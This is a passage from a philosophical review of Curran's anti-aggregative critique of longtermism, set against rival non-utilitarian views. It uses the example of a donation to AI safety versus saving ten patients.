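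The second problem is that a useless project can be approved as part of a justified program. Suppose a government builds 300 flood barriers that will almost certainly save thousands of people, then adds one in a valley where nobody lives. The enlarged program will still almost certainly save thousands. By Curran's reasoning, it would be justified as long as the extra barrier doesn't undermine the others and the money wouldn't otherwise satisfy at least as many equally strong complaints as the program does. By that standard, the government could also add Arthur's AI donation, since the ten patients are far fewer than the people the barriers will save. Judging each project by what it contributes would exclude these additions, but it would also exclude many of the useful barriers, because each one alone will probably save nobody.

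Her second answer avoids this by looking at why a project is unlikely to save lives. Earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work reliably in a disaster, and they seem unlikely to save anyone only because disasters are rare. Over a longer period, a disaster becomes more likely, so these measures become more likely to save someone. With extinction risks, Curran thinks the main doubt is whether our efforts would work at all, and considering a longer period doesn't remove that doubt.

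This distinction does not neatly separate natural disasters from extinction risks. A proven method of deflecting asteroids would resemble an earthquake-resistant building, although at Ord's rate of one in a million per century, the cumulative chance of an extinction-level strike would take around 70 million years to reach 50%. If researchers found a technique that reliably kept advanced AI under control, the chance that using it saved lives would equal the risk of catastrophe without it. This answer counts against spending on AI safety because we do not yet know what works, and research might change that.

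### What longtermists could still fund

Curran does not rule out helping the far future. On the ex ante view, longtermists should look for what she calls "sure thing" interventions, which are fairly certain to benefit the people they are meant for. Her simplest example is leaving money in trust.

Another option is to speed up progress. If living conditions keep improving, funding research or improving public health and literacy now could make people at any later date better off than they would otherwise have been. Some longtermist money would then go to the kind of work that global health donors already support. But Curran warns that advancing progress by five years might improve each life only slightly. Future people's complaints would then be weak, even if the benefit were very likely.

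The ex post view allows more, including reliable protection against serious harms that are likely to happen eventually. Curran also sees an advantage in how it handles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger offers such an enormous reward that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth any price. Discounting ex post complaints lets us turn the stranger down, but it also weakens the case for protecting people from any very small risk, so Curran has to consider longer periods to justify guarding against rare disasters.

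### When a government pays

Arthur's money would save ten people if he didn't spend it on AI safety. But a government can sometimes spread the cost so thinly that nobody loses much. In a country of 100 million people, for example, everyone might pay a $1 tax to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 2 million. If each person values the added safety at more than a dollar, everybody gains, and the tax can be justified without adding up different people's interests.

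In a footnote, Francis mentions a similar suggestion from Michael Otsuka. Otsuka points out that even someone who rejects all aggregation might defend a government policy of saving the greater expected number of people, because the policy is in each person's interests beforehand. This argument works best when people don't yet know who will need help. The policy is not in the interests of someone who is already dying and would rather the government spent the $100 million on treatment.

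In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the usual longtermist case goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify reducing extinction risk even at extreme cost to the present generation. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. To this they would add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

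Cost-benefit analysis normally adds up what different people would pay, so Curran could object to it when a few people bear heavy burdens to give many people tiny benefits. She would have much less reason to object to a tax that leaves every taxpayer better off. The case for public spending also doesn't settle what private donors should do. One reader of the chapter noted that a donor who cares only about people alive today might still do more good by giving to the best global health charities.

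## How does the critique compare with other non-utilitarian views of the far future?

Greaves and MacAskill think most non-utilitarians should be longtermists too. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises. The first is that people ought to choose the best option, or something close to it, when a great deal of value is at stake, no option seriously violates anyone's rights, and doing what is best requires fairly little sacrifice from them. The second is that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. So we ought to do roughly what is best in those decisions, which means what is best for the far future if longtermists are right about value.

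The first premise allows absolute prohibitions, perhaps on torture, and absolute permissions, perhaps to save one's own child. Only lesser rules and permissions have to give way. Greaves and MacAskill mention Kant's notorious refusal to allow a lie even to save a friend's life, and how war overrides people's usual freedom to stay with their families and avoid danger. Their clearest examples for the second premise are choosing a career and deciding where to donate money one has already decided to give away. Moving a donation from bednets to AI safety costs the donor nothing extra and violates no rights.

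Curran can accept the second premise but not the first. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, explains why the first premise seems more plausible than it is. When a lie would save ten lives, each of the ten people has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. But if we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die, the total at stake may be enormous, yet each person spared a broken nail would have only a weak claim compared with the person who would die.

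Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to vote, could offer any other particular person only a minute benefit, yet in at least some such cases people are plainly obliged to act. Heikkinen answers that partial aggregationists don't dismiss small benefits altogether, and would tell you to vote unless voting meant leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a note that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, which Arthur would do if he funded AI research.

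Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise for a different reason. She thinks the duty to help others is limited and leaves us latitude over whom to help. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* responds with a case in which pressing a button would send a robot lifeguard to rescue a drowning man. It argues that nobody has latitude to withhold a rescue that requires no sacrifice, and that it would be indecent to press a button that supports the arts instead of one that would avert a genocide. This is a strong reply to Unruh but not to Curran, since every victim of a genocide has a very strong claim. Unruh and Curran also disagree about Arthur. On Unruh's view, AI safety could be one of many acceptable ways for him to help, while Curran thinks it would be wrong for him to choose it over the ten patients.

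### Heikkinen and Moreno on small benefits and small chances

In Heikkinen's first case, Lisa must spend $1 million on medical treatment in the United States. She can either save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and reach at least a million people. The case has the same structure as Late Train, except that the small benefits are spread over centuries, so anyone who would stop the train should also save the one life. Because the case involves no small probabilities, it extends Curran's critique to projects that are sure to work, such as spreading slightly better values or reasoning skills.

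The second case is closer to Arthur's. Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI. Heikkinen judges claims ex ante, so it doesn't matter whether the beneficiaries of the research would live or die together. Each has only a tiny chance of benefiting, so the poor families' claims are stronger. Curran reaches her verdict on the ex post view as well, and there she needs the distinction between dependent and independent risks.

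Heikkinen's argument is simpler than Curran's but applies to fewer cases. He follows Johann Frick in treating complaints as only part of morality, so that he doesn't have to prefer one identified person to any number of statistical lives. He then has to stipulate that the AI donation does more expected good than the cash transfers, but not overwhelmingly more. Longtermists think the difference is overwhelming, so they could accept his verdict on Sarah and still reject it for the choices they care about. Curran's argument is meant to hold however large the difference is.

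Heikkinen also says more than Curran about people who will exist only if humanity survives. He suggests that coming into existence benefits a person less than escaping extreme poverty does, so humanity's survival resembles Lisa's foundation, which reliably provides many moderate benefits. This comparison is doubtful because, if existence is a benefit at all, a whole happy life seems to be a very large one. A better reason to give this benefit less weight is that nobody is worse off if the life never begins.

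Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, takes a much stricter view than either. She builds on John Taurek's case of six people who need a drug, where five could survive on a fifth of the supply each but David needs all of it. Taurek argues that saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, but that there is no further person for whom five deaths are worse than one. Moreno therefore rejects adding up harms across people in judgments of value as well as duty, and favors a 50-50 lottery between David and the five. Unlike Moreno, Curran grants that longtermists may be right about which outcome is best.

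Her view seems at first to support longtermism, but the result changes because we can do so little for the person with the strongest claim. That person probably lives in the future, because most people will live then and the worst-off person in history is likely to be among them. Like Curran, Moreno separates dependent from independent risks. Suppose we improve everyone's chance of survival by one in 1,000. This has only a 0.1% chance of saving anybody on a ship whose 1,000 passengers will all live or die together, but about a 63% chance of saving at least one of 1,000 patients whose risks are independent.

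Extinction and AI misalignment resemble the ship, since each would affect all later generations at once. Moreno tentatively concludes that non-aggregationists should focus on the near and medium term, perhaps including the next few centuries, when there will be more people to help than now but our efforts may still be fairly reliable. She would also support work on extinction risks if it were likely enough to succeed. But few people will accept her starting point, which implies that 10,000 fatal car accidents are no worse than one. Curran's partially aggregative version reaches much the same practical conclusion without relying on that starting point.

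### Demands, identities and rights

Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, agrees that aggregation creates a problem for the first premise. He uses Scanlon's example of a technician who is getting electric shocks during a World Cup match. Adding viewers can raise the value of an uninterrupted broadcast without limit, yet it seems at least permissible to interrupt it to free him.

Mogensen denies that aggregation is the main obstacle to longtermism. If a sure benefit to one person always took priority over tiny chances of similar benefits for each of many others, we should save one known patient rather than vaccinate a population, even if the vaccine would save trillions. He finds this too implausible to take seriously. The objection counts against Curran's ex ante argument, and against Heikkinen's view unless complaints are only part of morality. It does not refute Curran's ex post argument,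 because a large vaccination campaign will almost certainly save many people, whereas a donation to prevent extinction will almost certainly save nobody.

Mogensen thinks the non-identity problem matters more. Suppose Hiroko has an infection that would make any child she conceives now be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Waiting may be better, but Mogensen argues that it is plausibly not obligatory. It would be permissible for her to have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and also to remain childless rather than have a sighted child. It is then unclear why she must have the sighted child rather than the blind one. If she need not, she could presumably repeat the choice until the total value lost was as large as we like, so high stakes alone wouldn't create a duty to improve the far future.

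Greaves and MacAskill object that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people whose identities depend on our policies, and that governments clearly ought to prevent this damage. Mogensen's argument concerns making future lives better rather than ensuring that there are any. Still, if Hiroko may remain childless, it is hard to see how we could owe possible people their existence. Without such a duty, most of the 100 trillion would drop out of the longtermist's sum, but everyone alive today would still have a complaint against being killed. Curran's argument complements this one because she grants future people ordinary complaints but argues that those complaints are weak.

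In another paper, *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen considers how much we would have to sacrifice under longtermism. According to Rhys Southan's summary, economic models that give future welfare full weight imply that each generation should save between 50% and 97.5% of its income. Letting people favor themselves hardly reduces the sacrifice, because we would have to count our own lives a hundred million times as heavily as future ones to make much difference. Requiring only our fair share doesn't help either, because if every later generation did its part too, the future would probably be longer and better, so even more would depend on us.

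One could respond by capping the sacrifices morality can require. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that society is anywhere near such a cap. In any case, a cap limits only how much people must give, so preventing extinction could still take priority for every donation, whereas Curran's objection is about which causes the donations should go to.

Giacomo Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, asks instead what moral status people in the far future have now. He argues that "expected persons", those sufficiently likely to exist, already have rights against us. In his view, if we ignored climate change for the sake of trivial comforts, we would wrong people living two thousand years from now, even if a later generation solved the problem in time. But he argues that their present status is lower than ours. We care about expected persons only because we care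 about persons, and Floris holds that the source of a value is worth more than what derives its value from it.

Floris holds that serious interests of distant people can override trivial interests of ours, but that ours come first when the interests are equally weighty. If the money for climate policy could instead feed chronically malnourished people today, and as much was at stake for each group, he would feed them. He concludes that the far future is a key moral priority but not the most important one. Curran instead discounts a complaint because we can do little about it, however near or distant the person is.

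Floris says little about preventing extinction, and his view is hard to apply to it. He leaves open whether an expected person's status rises with their probability of existing. If it does, a higher risk of extinction weakens the rights of the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. He also compares interests of similar weight without saying how to add them up, so his view doesn't settle a choice between ten patients and billions of expected persons.

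In *From bednets to rocket ships* (2025), Elizabeth Hupfer also argues against neglecting the present for the sake of long-term efficiency, and she weighs humanity's survival against the needs of people alive today. Any view that balances the two will give extinction prevention a share of our resources, but won't set that share by the number of future people.

### Reasons to keep humanity going

Some non-utilitarians think we have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on benefiting future individuals. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their projects, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem much less worthwhile to them. If so, much of what we value now depends on other people living after us. In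 *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that our attachments, including our love of humanity, give us reasons to care about humanity's survival that don't come from a duty of beneficence.

Frick gives a less personal reason in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and that the right response is to help it continue. One might feel the same about a language or a species. It doesn't follow that we should create as many happy people as possible, just as valuing a language doesn't require maximizing the number of its speakers.

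Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also argues from contractualist premises in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) but reaches a different conclusion. She considers four objections to extinction: happy people would never be born, rational life and civilization would be lost, living people would suffer or die early, and living people would suffer psychologically. She accepts only the last two as reasons extinction would be wrong, because people who never exist cannot reject a principle and the loss of civilization does not in itself give anyone a complaint. Scheffler's thought experiment could strengthen the fourth objection, since people who expected humanity to end might find their own lives emptier. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would fall under the third objection.

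Curran considers only reasons of beneficence, so her argument doesn't refute Scheffler or Frick. Heikkinen notes that a duty to preserve humanity's cultural achievements might support something like longtermism. But such reasons may not be strong enough to outweigh the patients' complaints. A donation with a one-in-two-million chance of saving humanity has the same small chance of preserving its final value. The usual longtermist argument makes up for the low probability by multiplying it by trillions of lives. Frick can't do that if final value doesn't grow with the population. His view supports a serious effort to keep humanity going, but it would support a law that greatly reduced the risk much more clearly than Arthur's donation.

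### The price of rejecting longtermism

Hayden Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone is harder than its critics suppose. He addresses critics who think that helping future people would be no better than helping present ones, even if the future were very large and we had a real chance of improving it. He shows that these critics must give up principles most people find plausible.

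A small example with one present person and two future people shows how one of his proofs works. An okay life counts as 0 and a great life as 1. Improving the future changes who is born, so the future people are Ann and Bob in one outcome and Cai and Dee in another.

| Outcome | Present person | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Great future | 0 | Cai 1, Dee 1 |
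| Reshuffled | 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

The great future and the reshuffled outcome each contain two great lives and one okay life. If it doesn't matter who has which life, they are equally good. But the reshuffled outcome is better than the great present, because Ann gains and nobody loses. So the great future is also better than the great present. To deny this, a critic must say that it matters who has which life, that helping Ann without making anyone worse off is no improvement, or that "better than" is not transitive, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

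Wilkinson then adds risk. He starts with a certainty of the great future, then repeatedly lowers its probability very slightly while making the lives in it vastly better. If each change is an improvement, even a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic future is eventually better than a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive now. Critics can avoid this conclusion only by accepting what he calls timidity, the view that at some point no gain, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability.

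Wilkinson adds the principle that an extra person with an excellent life doesn't make an outcome worse, so that his results cover efforts that also make the future population larger. This brings the results closer to covering extinction risk, but he is still comparing a future with people in it to a larger, happier one. The principle doesn't imply that the extra person makes the outcome better, so a critic could accept it and still deny that a populated future is better than an empty one.

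He concludes that anyone who wants to reject longtermism should appeal to facts about the world, as David Thorstad does when he doubts that reducing existential risk has such high expected value.

Moreno thinks one outcome is better than another only if it is better for the people in it, so she must reject Wilkinson's claim that the great future and the reshuffled outcome are equally good. Curran can accept all of Wilkinson's principles, because they concern which outcomes and gambles are better, and she objects to the step from there to what we ought to do. Her objection also relies on the fact that we can barely improve any one future person's prospects. If a project offered each future person a gain so large that even a small chance of it mattered as much as what a patient stands to lose, their complaints would be strong on her view too.

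Curran faces a similar problem about duty, however. Suppose we can either save ten people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving a thousand people together. A partial aggregationist should take the chance, because the complaints are almost equally strong and far more of them favor it. We can then keep giving up a little probability in return for many more lives, until we have a one-in-two-million chance of saving an immense population. Each trade seems right, yet Curran would save the original ten rather than take the final gamble. Her partially aggregative view therefore implies that "ought to choose this over that" is not transitive. Someone who rejects aggregation entirely avoids the cycle by refusing the first trade, however many people it would save, unless they let numbers decide when complaints are nearly equal.

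Mogensen gives some reason to think that moral verdicts can form cycles even though betterness can't. You may attempt a dangerous rescue instead of keeping a lunch appointment, and you may play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but you may not skip lunch to play video games. This is because a reason can be strong enough to justify the rescue but not to require it. Curran would explain her cycle by saying that a complaint can be relevant against one rival and irrelevant against another. That is easy to accept when the complaints range from headaches to deaths, but harder when every complaint is about death and only the probability changes.
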